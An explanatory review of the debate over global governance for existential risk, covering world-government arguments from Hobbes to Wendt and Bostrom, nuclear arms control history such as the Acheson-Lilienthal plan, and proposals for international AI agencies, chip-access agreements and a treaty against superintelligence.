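# Global governance institutions for existential risk and automation: the arguments for and against

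## What global governance means and what is claimed for it

Global governance is the set of rules, treaties and organisations through which states and others manage the problems they share. Examples include the agreements that protect the ozone layer, bans on certain kinds of weapons, and government efforts to stop a financial crisis in one country from spreading to others. All of this operates without a world government. States negotiate most of the rules, international officials help administer them, and companies and campaign groups often help write them.

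The phrase "global governance" dates from the 1970s but became common only around 1990, when several public figures who had served on a UN commission on environment and development began using it as the name for a programme of reform. Some of them later worked on the Commission on Global Governance's *Our Global Neighborhood* (1995), whose definition is still the standard one. It defines governance as the sum of the ways in which "individuals and institutions, public and private, manage their common affairs". This is broad enough to include a neighbourhood co-operative that looks after a water pipe and a stock exchange that regulates itself. The Commission counted informal arrangements as well as bodies with the power to enforce compliance, and added that none of this implied a world government or a world federation.

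Koenig-Archibugi (2019), in *Global governance*, distinguishes governance from government. Governance means setting up and running rules that help people or states to coordinate, while government means an organisation in charge of administering and enforcing such rules. The world has a good deal of governance but no government. He also points out that "global governance" is both a research term for what already goes on and the slogan of a reform movement. The distinction matters because research showing that global governance exists does not show that it works, and campaigners who call for it usually want more of it or a better kind.

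World government is a much more definite idea than global governance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes it as "all humankind united under one common political authority". Richard Falk, a legal scholar who would prefer not to have one, listed its minimum features: compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some central leadership. The philosopher Thomas Pogge has proposed something in between, with central organs having the final say in some areas and states keeping it in others. The main difference is that a state that lost a dispute would have to obey a world government, while under global governance as it stands it can often refuse or leave.

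### Sovereignty and anarchy

The right to refuse is part of sovereignty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines as "supreme authority within a territory". Authority is a right to command, not just the power to compel. It is supreme if nobody inside the borders outranks its holder, and it covers people because of where they are, whatever their nation or religion. Sovereignty also means that other states may not interfere and that the state is free to accept or reject rules from abroad.

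A state can share control of some matters and still be sovereign. Many members of the European Union decide their own defence policy but handle trade, and in many cases their currency, jointly under EU law. Much of the dispute over global governance is about how many outside rules a state can accept, and on which subjects, before its independence becomes a formality.

Sovereign states have no authority above them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. They do not mean chaos, and they disagree about how much order anarchy allows. Koenig-Archibugi reports that realists recognise only two sources of order: a balance of power, in which states line up against whoever threatens them, and the dominance of one very strong state. Realists think international institutions reflect the wishes of the powerful and change little by themselves. Institutionalists agree that states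 matter most but argue that institutions alter what states find it sensible to do. For example, an inspection agency makes cheating easier to spot, so states can trust each other's promises more and take less risk in keeping their own. If the realists are right, designing better institutions is close to a waste of time, which is a particular problem for proposals that consist mostly of institutional design.

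### The bodies that already exist

Two of the four names that come up often in these debates are organs of the United Nations (UN). Governments drew up the UN Charter in 1945 on the principle of the "sovereign equality" of all members. The Charter bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, except when the Security Council takes enforcement action.

Every member state has one vote in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter and controls the UN's budget, but it can only make recommendations on peace, weapons or economic policy.

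The Security Council has fifteen members, and its decisions bind every UN member. It can order economic sanctions or military action to deal with a threat to peace. Such a decision needs nine votes, and any one of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. The Council has no army, so it depends on UN members to supply troops.

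The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Its text, in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), sets out a bargain between unequal parties. States that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 promise not to pass such weapons on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All the others promise never to acquire them and to accept inspection, and in return they keep the right to civil nuclear power. UNODA reports that 191 states have joined. Any of them may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, so even this treaty leaves each state to decide whether to remain bound. Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*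 (Goodman, 2026) recounts how the last three meetings, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended in deadlock.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is not a party to the treaty but checks compliance with it. Each state without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the agency, whose inspectors then verify that the state is not diverting nuclear material into bombs. Inspectors cannot punish a breach, but the agency's board must report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly, according to a 2022 study by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, which counted six cases of non-compliance up to then. Any permanent member of the Security Council can then veto action by the Council. Inspectors also cannot force their way into a country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, the agency has stopped almost all its safeguards work in Iran since the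 United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February 2026.

### Two sizes of catastrophe, and automation

People who want stronger institutions often appeal to very large dangers. One kind is a global catastrophic risk, which is a risk of very large worldwide harm from which humanity could recover. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 3 to 6 per cent of the world's population. A pandemic several times as deadly would be a global catastrophe, but the survivors could still rebuild.

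An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some writers class existential risks as the most extreme global catastrophic risks, which is fine as long as they distinguish permanent losses from recoverable ones. Humanity could permanently lose its potential even if many people survived, for example through an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Some critics of global institutions fear that those institutions could produce such a tyranny.

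Automation is the replacement of human work by machines and software, including artificial intelligence (AI). In a sense, it is a different kind of problem from nuclear war. AI enters the debate both as a technology that might escape human control and as a substitute for human workers, and these two worries call for different remedies. For example, inspectors looking for dangerous AI systems would not help a clerk who had been replaced by a safe one.

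### The claim

Writers at Vision of Earth, a website that promotes closer cooperation between countries, claim that humanity needs effective global governance to end armed conflict and to deal with technological risk and automation. They consider existential risk the most important challenge that global governance must meet. Their essay has no date, but its notes refer to a source they consulted in July 2017.

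The essay argues that violence, disease and other problems now routinely cross borders, and that better technology keeps increasing the harm people can do to humanity. Its examples are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, nanotechnology and an out-of-control AI. One capable country could deal with some dangers for everyone, but others might require every country to act, with no room for failure, and governments acting separately may not manage that. The essay also argues that modest improvements in coordination, with existing technology, could greatly improve human wellbeing.

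The writers consider global governance effective if it "tackles these issues better than the regional governments of the world can independently". "Regional governments" presumably means the governments of particular parts of the world, especially national ones.

This test is useful because it compares global governance with states acting alone, but it sets a much lower bar than the promise attached to it. An institution that prevented one war in ten would pass, though armed conflict would be far from over. The test also makes part of the claim true by definition, because if effective governance means whatever outperforms states acting alone, humanity must handle its problems better with it than without it. Whether any real institution passes, and on which problems, remains open. Passing would show that an institution is useful but not that it is necessary, since states might cope tolerably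 well alone, though less well than with the institution.

The baseline is also questionable, because states rarely act in complete independence. They form alliances, make deals with a single rival and coordinate with a few like-minded neighbours. A worldwide body might easily do better than isolated governments but worse than an agreement among the three or four countries that matter most for a given technology. Advocates of worldwide institutions also need to show that these would do better than such an agreement, and the test does not include that comparison.

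The ranking is the least developed part. Vision of Earth calls existential risk the most important challenge, then sorts existential dangers by how many countries must act to prevent them. That measures how hard a danger is to govern, but not how much it matters compared with a war already under way. The categories also overlap. The essay lists nuclear weapons among the threats to the species and armed conflict among the problems that do not necessarily threaten it, but a nuclear war would be an armed conflict. An institution that kept the great powers at peace would address both.

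### Four questions and three kinds of objection

The claim combines four questions that can have different answers. The first is whether global governance is needed, and the second is which problem it should address first. The third is whether anyone can build institutions that work, given that the states they are supposed to restrain must agree to them. The fourth is whether such institutions would be safe and have a right to be obeyed.

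Someone can believe that an international federation is needed and also that it is infeasible and possibly dangerous, as Jean-Jacques Rousseau did. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre had proposed a permanent federation of European princes, with a congress to settle their disputes and a joint army to punish any member who defied it. In passages quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on world government, Rousseau judged the plan entirely rational but thought the princes would never agree to it. He believed that only a revolution could bring it about, and that the revolution might immediately do more harm than the federation would prevent for ages.

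The entry groups the objections to world government into three categories: feasibility, desirability and necessity. Realists argue that it is infeasible because states guard their authority and nobody has the power to make them give it up. Thomas Hobbes gave the earliest version of the argument that it is unnecessary. He wrote that individuals without a ruler live in misery, but states without a ruler can still protect their subjects' livelihoods. The case for a ruler over states is therefore weaker, and leagues between them may be enough. Immanuel Kant made the classic case that world government is undesirable, arguing that a universal despotism would end in "the graveyard of freedom" and that its laws would lose force as its territory grew. None of these categories covers the question of priorities. Someone can want strong international institutions and still think they should put preventing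 today's wars ahead of preventing extinction.

Three objections recur in arguments about global governance. Two of them each fit neatly under one heading, but the objection from sovereignty can concern feasibility, necessity or desirability. "States will never give up control" is a claim about feasibility, "states can handle this themselves" is about necessity, and "a people has the right to govern itself" is about desirability. Defenders of sovereignty often switch between these claims, and a reply to one doesn't answer the others. For instance, evidence that states sign and keep arms treaties would count against the claim that they will never give up control, but not against the claim that a people has the right to govern itself.

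The objection from legitimacy is about whether global governance is desirable. An institution can be useful, and people can even believe in it, without it having any right to rule them. This objection can be made against existing institutions as well as a world state. The legal scholar B. S. Chimni argues that economic institutions such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund serve powerful states and transnational capital at the expense of poorer countries, which have little say in their decisions.

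The objection from entrenched power is also about desirability. It is a version of Kant's fear in which despotism lasts, because those subject to a global authority could no longer remove or correct it. Its force depends heavily on the institution. An agency with a few hundred inspectors and no soldiers seems unlikely to become a world despot. The danger is much more plausible with a government that had sole control of all offensive weapons, as Albert Einstein proposed in 1946. A global tyranny that nobody could ever end would itself be an existential catastrophe, so even those who put existential risk first have to count it among the dangers.

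## The case for a world government

Arguments for a world government usually begin by comparing states with people. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a ruler live in constant danger, because even a weak person can kill a strong one. He concluded that everyone does better by obeying a common power that protects them all. States have no such power above them, so if they are enough like Hobbes's individuals, they have the same reason to want one.

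States arm against each other out of fear. A government can't be sure what its neighbours intend and has nobody to call for help, so it builds up its own forces. The neighbours notice and do the same, even if none of them had planned an attack. Scholars call this the security dilemma. The political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) points out in *Why a World State is Inevitable* that the dilemma also makes weapons more destructive over time. A state with better weapons may win the next war, so its rivals have to match it or risk defeat.

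Hobbes exempted states from his argument for a sovereign, partly because they are much harder to destroy than people. A kingdom could lose a battle, or even a province, and survive. The modern case for a world government rests largely on the claim that states are no longer so hard to destroy.

### The nuclear one-worlders

After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, some scientists and writers concluded that nuclear weapons had left sovereign states unable to protect their people and that only a world state could. Scholars call this view nuclear one-worldism.

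Albert Einstein had favoured a world government before the atomic bomb and won more attention for the idea afterwards. His 1946 plan would have given this government all offensive weapons and the power to settle disputes between nations by judicial decision, under a constitution the nations had approved. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also wanted a world authority with a monopoly of the most dangerous weapons. The United World Federalists, a campaign group founded in 1947, hoped to turn the United Nations into a federation with power over armaments.

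The American writer James Burnham argued in 1947 that nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire with an absolute monopoly on them (Jebari and Adler, 2025, *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a world state could only come about through conquest, not by agreement between states.

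The political scientist Daniel Deudney later generalized the argument. He argued that as weapons become more destructive, states must be larger to protect their people. Gunpowder and artillery helped the stronger states of late medieval Europe expand at the expense of weaker ones. Nuclear missiles can cross any frontier and destroy a whole country in a single attack, so even the largest states are now too small. Deudney compares earlier states to billiard balls, which collide and roll on, and nuclear-age states to eggs. On this view, Hobbes's reason for exempting states no longer holds.

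The Cold War soon obstructed the movement. Soviet leaders treated Western plans for a world federation as attempts to impose American capitalism on everyone, and no federation could be universal without the Soviet Union. Burnham predicted either empire or destruction, but neither has happened so far, after almost eighty years. This may be evidence that sovereign states can live with nuclear weapons, or only evidence of good luck.

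### Wendt's five stages

Wendt accepts much of this reasoning but doesn't think fear of destruction would be enough to produce a world state. He draws two objections from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. First, nuclear states can deter each other, because an attacker can't expect to survive the retaliation, and they may prefer this stand-off to giving up their independence. Second, Hobbes was explaining why people should obey a state that already exists. Creating one is harder because, although everyone might be safer if all submitted together, whoever disarms first is at the mercy of the rest.

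Wendt's solution is to add a second motive, taken from the philosopher Hegel, which is that people want recognition as well as safety. To recognise someone is to accept that they matter, so that there are limits on how you may treat them and you owe them reasons if you exceed those limits. Wendt thinks people want this about as much as they want security, which is why so many have risked their lives for it. Groups want it too, since people whose nation doesn't matter to foreigners can't expect those foreigners to respect them as individuals.

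Unequal recognition tends not to last, because those who are denied it eventually resist, and suppressing them takes a lot of resources. Hegel added that the master gets little satisfaction from a slave's respect, because he has already decided that the slave's opinion is worthless. Wendt argues that in the long run the only way to get secure recognition is to give it in return.

By a world state he means an organisation with a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. It would not need a single army or a single leader, and its members could keep their own cultures, economies and local politics. Wendt says that a "completed" European Union extended to the whole globe would qualify. He describes five stages on the way to it, each unstable until the last:

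1. In a system of states, nobody recognises anybody, and states regard each other as enemies whom they may conquer. A conqueror who denies his victims equal standing will eventually face revolt. Evenly matched enemies wear each other out until they agree to recognise each other.
2. In a society of states, governments accept each other's sovereignty, as European states did from 1648, but still fight limited wars. These wars become more costly as weapons improve. People whose country already has recognition also see less reason to die for it, and they press their leaders to stop.
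3. In a world society, states settle disputes peacefully and recognise each other's citizens as well as each other's governments. They have no duty to help a victim of aggression, though, so one state that turns violent after a revolution can threaten the rest.
4. Under collective security, every state defends every other. Each keeps the right to leave and rearm, however, so its neighbours depend on its continued goodwill.
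5. In a world state, the members transfer that right to a common authority, which can enforce everyone's standing and prevent secession.

Wendt presents these as problems the world has to solve. It could skip a stage or slip back for a while, but he argues that if it slips back, it will again have reason to leave the earlier stage.

The last step is the hardest to believe, because the great powers would give up the most. Wendt argues that destructive weapons will spread until small states and armed groups can threaten even the strongest countries, and that smaller states may federate into new great powers. He argues that the strong will then prefer a law that binds everyone. This could happen, but strong states could also attack a dangerous weak state, as the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, or agree among themselves to keep the weak disarmed. Wendt would say that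 this kind of agreement can't last, but he offers little evidence about how long it might hold.

Wendt also uses "inevitable" in a special sense. He compares the international system to an embryo, which will become an adult unless disease or death interrupts it. His examples of possible interruptions are an asteroid impact, a plague and an ecological collapse. He doesn't list nuclear war, although he suggests that the memory of a regional nuclear war might push countries together. An all-out nuclear war would come from inside the system and might leave nothing to develop further. So a world state is inevitable only if humanity first avoids the kind of war that a world state is supposed to prevent.

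### Bostrom's singleton and the urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, starts from problems that a divided world may be unable to solve. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A democratic or dictatorial world government could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on each other.

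A singleton, such as a world government, could solve global coordination problems. It could stop an arms race that none of the participants can safely leave, or prevent one country from using a technological breakthrough to seize most of the world's resources. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, since human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. He also warns that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too.

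Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason for wanting global coordination. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where no ball can be put back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

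His main illustration is an alternative history of the atom bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In his version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could try to suppress the discovery, but other scientists would make it again, and no government could remove all the glass, metal and batteries from the economy. Some people would use the method to destroy cities.

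Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, the world cannot reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Many such disasters would be global catastrophes but not existential ones.

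Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's illustration | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | The glass-and-metal bomb | Preventive policing in every country, and global governance if some countries refuse |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Global governance |
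| 2b | Very many people have an incentive to do slight harm, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, so that every state regulates |
| 0 | A technology that seems safe carries a hidden danger | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution and better risk assessment, with limited reliability |

Bostrom considers two ways to avoid these dangers without stronger government. One is to restrict technology. Halting all invention would be close to impossible, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Discouraging particular lines of research, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium, is sensible but mostly delays the dangers.

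The other approach is to change what people want. Halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would help very little if one person could do it alone. Nobody knows how destructive a future weapon would be, so nobody knows how many attackers it would take. Bostrom therefore finds it plausible that halving the number of would-be attackers would cut the risk from Type 1 dangers by only 5 or 10 per cent.

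Some dangers would require both policing and global governance. If any trained biologist could make a pathogen capable of killing billions, every state would have to watch its people closely enough to intercept the first attempt, because punishing the culprit afterwards would be useless. Some states would decline, perhaps because their constitutions protect privacy, and an attacker could work there. So somebody would also need the power to make every state comply.

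The argument is valid, but it depends on the hypothesis being true. Bostrom regards that as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. He also sets aside most of the costs, including the danger that such surveillance would serve a tyranny. He wants the ability to solve a few coordination problems with enormous stakes, which does not quite amount to wanting a world government, and he accepts that in theory one dominant superpower could solve them by imposing its will in an emergency. The argument does not cover Type 0 accidents, since by definition even well-coordinated governments would judge the technology worth using.

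### Three routes to a lower risk of extinction

Karim Jebari and Julia Adler, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden, make the most direct argument that global political unity would help humanity survive. They define a "world system of governance" as a set of global political institutions that would greatly reduce the risk of war between states, have an authority that its members see as legitimate for settling their conflicts, and make global cooperation much easier. Either a centralised world state or a voluntary union of sovereign states with dense enough ties could meet this definition.

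Proponents first argue that a world government would lower existential risk by reducing wars between great powers. They argue that only a very large nuclear exchange could cause a nuclear winter severe enough to threaten extinction, and only great powers are likely to fight one. Even a war between India and Pakistan with their present arsenals probably would not cause so severe a winter, on the evidence they cite. A system that prevented great-power war would therefore remove most of the extinction risk from nuclear weapons, even if smaller wars continued.

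The second benefit is less competition between great powers in peacetime. Rivals rush to build dangerous technologies and neglect safety, and ending the rivalry would remove much of the reason to rush. The Soviet bioweapons programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores. Jebari and Adler expect the same pressures in AI, where fear of falling behind encourages an arms race and mistrust makes regulation too weak.

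The third is better cooperation, which matters most for dangers that nobody intends, such as asteroid strikes. A system that could push an asteroid away from Earth could presumably push one towards it, and the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that without trusted global institutions such a system would increase the risk of extinction. Less war and less rivalry would already help with engineered diseases, and cooperation would add common rules. Governments spent about $2.4 trillion on their armed forces in 2023, and cooperation would also free some of that money, though Jebari and Adler admit that governments might not spend the savings on reducing risk.

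The philosopher David Thorstad objects that unity would change too little. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so a world government would have only about twenty times as much reason to care about human survival as the United States does. He does not think this would reassure someone who believes the risk is high. Jebari and Adler reply that unity would help by removing rivals, not by making governments care more. A government that cares a great deal about survival can still join an arms race if it doesn't trust its rival. This reply seems right, and it is the best part of their case.

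However, they define the system partly by its success in preventing war, so it follows almost automatically that having one would reduce the risk from war. Vision of Earth's definition of effective governance had the same problem. Their definition of the system is also so broad that the argument supports a worldwide union on the European model just as much as a world government.

Jebari and Adler also disagree with Bostrom about terrorists. They discount the threat because, with today's weapons of mass destruction, only large-scale use threatens extinction. Bostrom worries about a future weapon that could threaten extinction even if used on a small scale, and peace between the great powers would not keep such a weapon from a lone biologist.

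### Are states enough like people?

The comparison between states and Hobbes's individuals is weakest on retaliation. Unlike a murdered person, a state with nuclear missiles on submarines can destroy its attacker after losing its own cities, and the attacker knows this in advance.

This protection depends on technology. If an enemy could find all the submarines, striking first might be safe, and each side would worry that the other was about to attack. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a time in the Cold War when the United States knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. He also cites research suggesting that better sensors, drones and AI now threaten smaller nuclear arsenals. States could resemble Hobbes's individuals much more closely than they do today.

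People also disagree about how well deterrence has worked so far. President Kennedy believed that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war, while the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the risk has always been very low. If Kennedy was even roughly right, states have an urgent reason to accept some restraint on their weapons, though it would not follow that the restraint has to come from a common ruler.

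Another difficulty is that states would hand over their weapons only if they were confident that nobody was cheating and that the new authority would treat them fairly. By the time they trusted each other that much, most of the danger of war between them would have passed. Wendt can reply that trust may fade and that a world state would preserve it. That is a reason to want a world state to secure peace once states have mostly achieved it. Advocates who want one to make peace between hostile powers need a different argument.

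### Civil war instead of war

A world state would end war between sovereign states because separate sovereign states would no longer exist. But people might still fight civil wars. Waltz and other critics have argued that resistance to an oppressive world government could lead to endless civil wars.

Wendt thinks a world state that recognised everyone equally would give people little cause to rebel, and he says any remaining violence would count as crime, but a rebellion could be just as deadly if it were classed as a crime. His design also lets countries keep their national armies, which would make it easier for them to join but leave discontented members able to fight. Disarming the members would solve this, but everyone's safety would then depend on who controlled the central government. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three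 of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

This objection is weaker if the aim is only to prevent extinction. A world state that had frequent small civil wars but had dismantled its large nuclear arsenals would still face a much lower risk of extinction than the world does now. But it would not achieve the end to armed conflict that advocates such as Vision of Earth also promise.

### A forecast for the next two centuries

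Even if a world state is coming, it may come too late. Wendt guesses that it will emerge in "100–200(?) years"; in a January 2003 draft, he had guessed 100. He says his theory doesn't depend on the date. That is reasonable for a theory of where history is going, but it gives little help to anyone deciding what to do about a danger in the next twenty years.

Jebari and Adler argue that unification is more likely to take a few centuries than a few millennia. They cite the growth of bodies such as the International Criminal Court, and the rise in world trade from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022. This is weak evidence, because trade can grow for decades without leading to political union, and the European powers traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914. A slow forecast is still enough to support their claim that humanity could have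 a long future if it survives the present "time of perils", but a unification that is centuries away would offer little protection in the meantime.

Bostrom's argument makes the timing problem worse. He doubts that governments could wait for a black ball to appear and then build the institutions to deal with it, because negotiations take years and the warning might last only days. Decades of effort have produced only limited nuclear disarmament, although governments understood the threat. If they could not agree to more than that, it is hard to see why they would submit to a world authority because of an invention that does not yet exist.

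The faster routes to unity are worse because they involve war. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars, and that a war fought with weapons of mass destruction might speed up the creation of a singleton. Burnham's route was conquest, which among nuclear powers would risk the disaster that unity was meant to prevent. Wendt warns that people who believe a world state is inevitable might use that belief to justify war against those who resist it.

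### Binding the weapons instead

Deudney agrees with the nuclear one-worlders about the problem but rejects their solution. Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* presents Deudney's position as one of two "radical" answers to the nuclear problem, the other being that only an authoritative world state can solve it. Both camps believe that the present system of states cannot.

Deudney regards a top-down world state as impractical and prone to despotism. He proposes instead that states bind one another by reducing their nuclear forces, keeping the parts of their weapons separate and slowing the procedures for using them, so that nobody could launch a sudden attack. Several independent authorities would have to agree before anyone could use the remaining weapons. States would still have some deterrent, and no central government would take possession of the weapons. He draws on the republican tradition,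 in which divided powers check each other, and calls the result "negarchy" to distinguish it from both anarchy and hierarchy.

Deudney's arrangement better fits the danger he starts from, which is that nuclear weapons let a few people destroy whole countries very quickly. It would take away that ability directly, without states first having to merge their identities or agree on a common government. It would also make a nuclear civil war less likely, because no single capital would hold an arsenal for plotters to seize.

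Wendt objects that under any scheme of this kind a great power could still break the rules, and that only a common authority could stop it. Deudney answers that all states, including the strongest, would have reason to maintain the regime because it would matter so much to their security. How well this works would depend on how quickly other states could detect a breach and respond. The regime also wouldn't address weapons that governments don't control. To guard against a small group with a home-made pathogen, states that had restricted each other's missiles would still need a way to monitor laboratories in every country, and Deudney's model gives them no extra power to do so.

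## The case for treaties and agencies aimed at particular dangers

Many people want some dangers put under international control without a world government. They would write a separate treaty for each danger and create an agency with just enough power to make it work. States would keep their sovereignty over everything else. Rivals could sign such a treaty without trusting each other in general, because they would have to agree about only one thing. If one treaty failed, the others could survive. The usual model is the NPT and the IAEA's nuclear inspectors, though the first attempt at nuclear control was much more ambitious.

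### The plan to own the world's uranium

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but its government expected others to build them. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on how to respond. A group of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, did most of the committee's work, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as the group's leading scientist. The government published their proposal, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in March.

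The consultants decided that banning the bomb and sending inspectors to check would not be enough. A country with its own uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors would be only a few steps from a bomb. Inspectors would have to work out whether engineers doing lawful work had unlawful plans.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, and own and run every plant capable of making bomb material. The authority would also research atomic explosives, so that its staff knew at least as much as anyone trying to cheat. Countries and companies could do less dangerous work, such as running small research reactors, under licence.

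This would have made inspection easier. Only the Authority could lawfully run an enrichment plant, so any other enrichment plant an inspector found would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have theirs, and would have some time to react before that government could use the seized plants to make bombs.

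President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added a demand for swift and certain penalties for violators, and he wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over those penalties. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the delegates. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

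Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons, then destroy all existing ones within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. His proposal also kept the veto.

Soviet leaders had several reasons to fear Baruch's version. The United States and its friends had a majority in the UN and would probably have had one in the Authority too. With no veto to stop it, that majority could have run part of Soviet industry and voted for sanctions or even war. Inspectors would have travelled through a very secretive country and seen its military sites. The Soviet Union would have had to give up its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would still have known how to make them.

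American officials feared a different kind of cheating, and each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The Soviet army was by far the largest in Europe, and the United States relied on the bomb to offset it. If the United States destroyed its bombs in return for a promise, it could not know whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own, as it in fact was.

The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The endorsement was useless without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

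Acheson thought the attack on the veto was pointless because, if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were. He was probably right, but keeping the veto would not have saved the plan, because Stalin wanted a bomb and neither side would have accepted the sequence of disarmament steps the other wanted.

The institutions that governments later created were much more modest. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but doesn't own them, and the NPT let five countries keep their arsenals. Supporters of narrow institutions can conclude that institutions succeed by requiring less of governments. Another possible conclusion, which the nuclear one-worlders drew, is that governments will accept only institutions too weak for the danger.

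### Agencies for AI

Proposals for governing AI borrow heavily from this history. Researchers reviewed 49 proposals for new international bodies in the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*. Most of what such bodies might do falls under one of the four types that Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*:

| Institution | What it would do | Existing body of a similar kind | Main difficulty |
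|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about the risks and benefits | The UN's climate science panel | Keeping politics out of its findings |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | The IAEA | AI changes faster than standards, and countries need a reason to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines | Useful systems can also be misused, and many countries lack the means to benefit from them |
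| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to work on making AI safe | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting companies to open their models to it |

Only the governance organization would restrict anyone. The other three could do useful work without inspecting data centres, so they would be easier to set up but unable to stop a reckless developer.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, tries to solve the problem of getting countries to join. His answer is access to the specialised chips that companies need to train advanced AI. He proposes four institutions that depend on one another:

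1. Each government regulates the largest training runs in its own country. Developers would notify it in advance, assess the risks and submit the finished model for independent testing. The trigger would be the amount of computing power, or compute, used in training. Belfield takes a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetical steps.
2. An International AI Agency writes common standards, monitors whether countries apply them and helps to spread the benefits of AI. The IAEA has the same double task for nuclear energy.
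3. A Secure Chips Agreement lets a country import the most advanced chips only if the agency has certified its regulation.
4. The United States and its allies build the most advanced AI together in a public-private partnership, in place of separate projects run by companies or single states.

Chips suit this purpose because so few companies make them. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. His plan would also develop in stages, so everyone would not have to sign at once. National testing institutes would share methods, these would become standards, and an agency would eventually check them. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an essay from the National University of Singapore, similarly argues that a coalition of willing states should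 start without waiting for a universal treaty.

Governments can also undo steps in a gradual plan. When Belfield wrote in 2024, a US executive order required developers to report their largest training runs. The United States revoked it in January 2025, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

Belfield's fourth institution also fits badly with the other three. An agency can reassure rivals only if they believe it is neutral. China would have little reason to believe that if the agency used its certificates to decide who could buy chips while an American-led project built the most powerful systems. Soviet leaders said much the same about Baruch's Authority. Belfield allows for agreements with adversaries, but only as the project's last phase.

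### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Belfield wants AI development to continue under supervision, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to stop the most dangerous part of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out their proposed treaty of fifteen articles and defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They think building it with present methods would probably lead to human extinction, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades.

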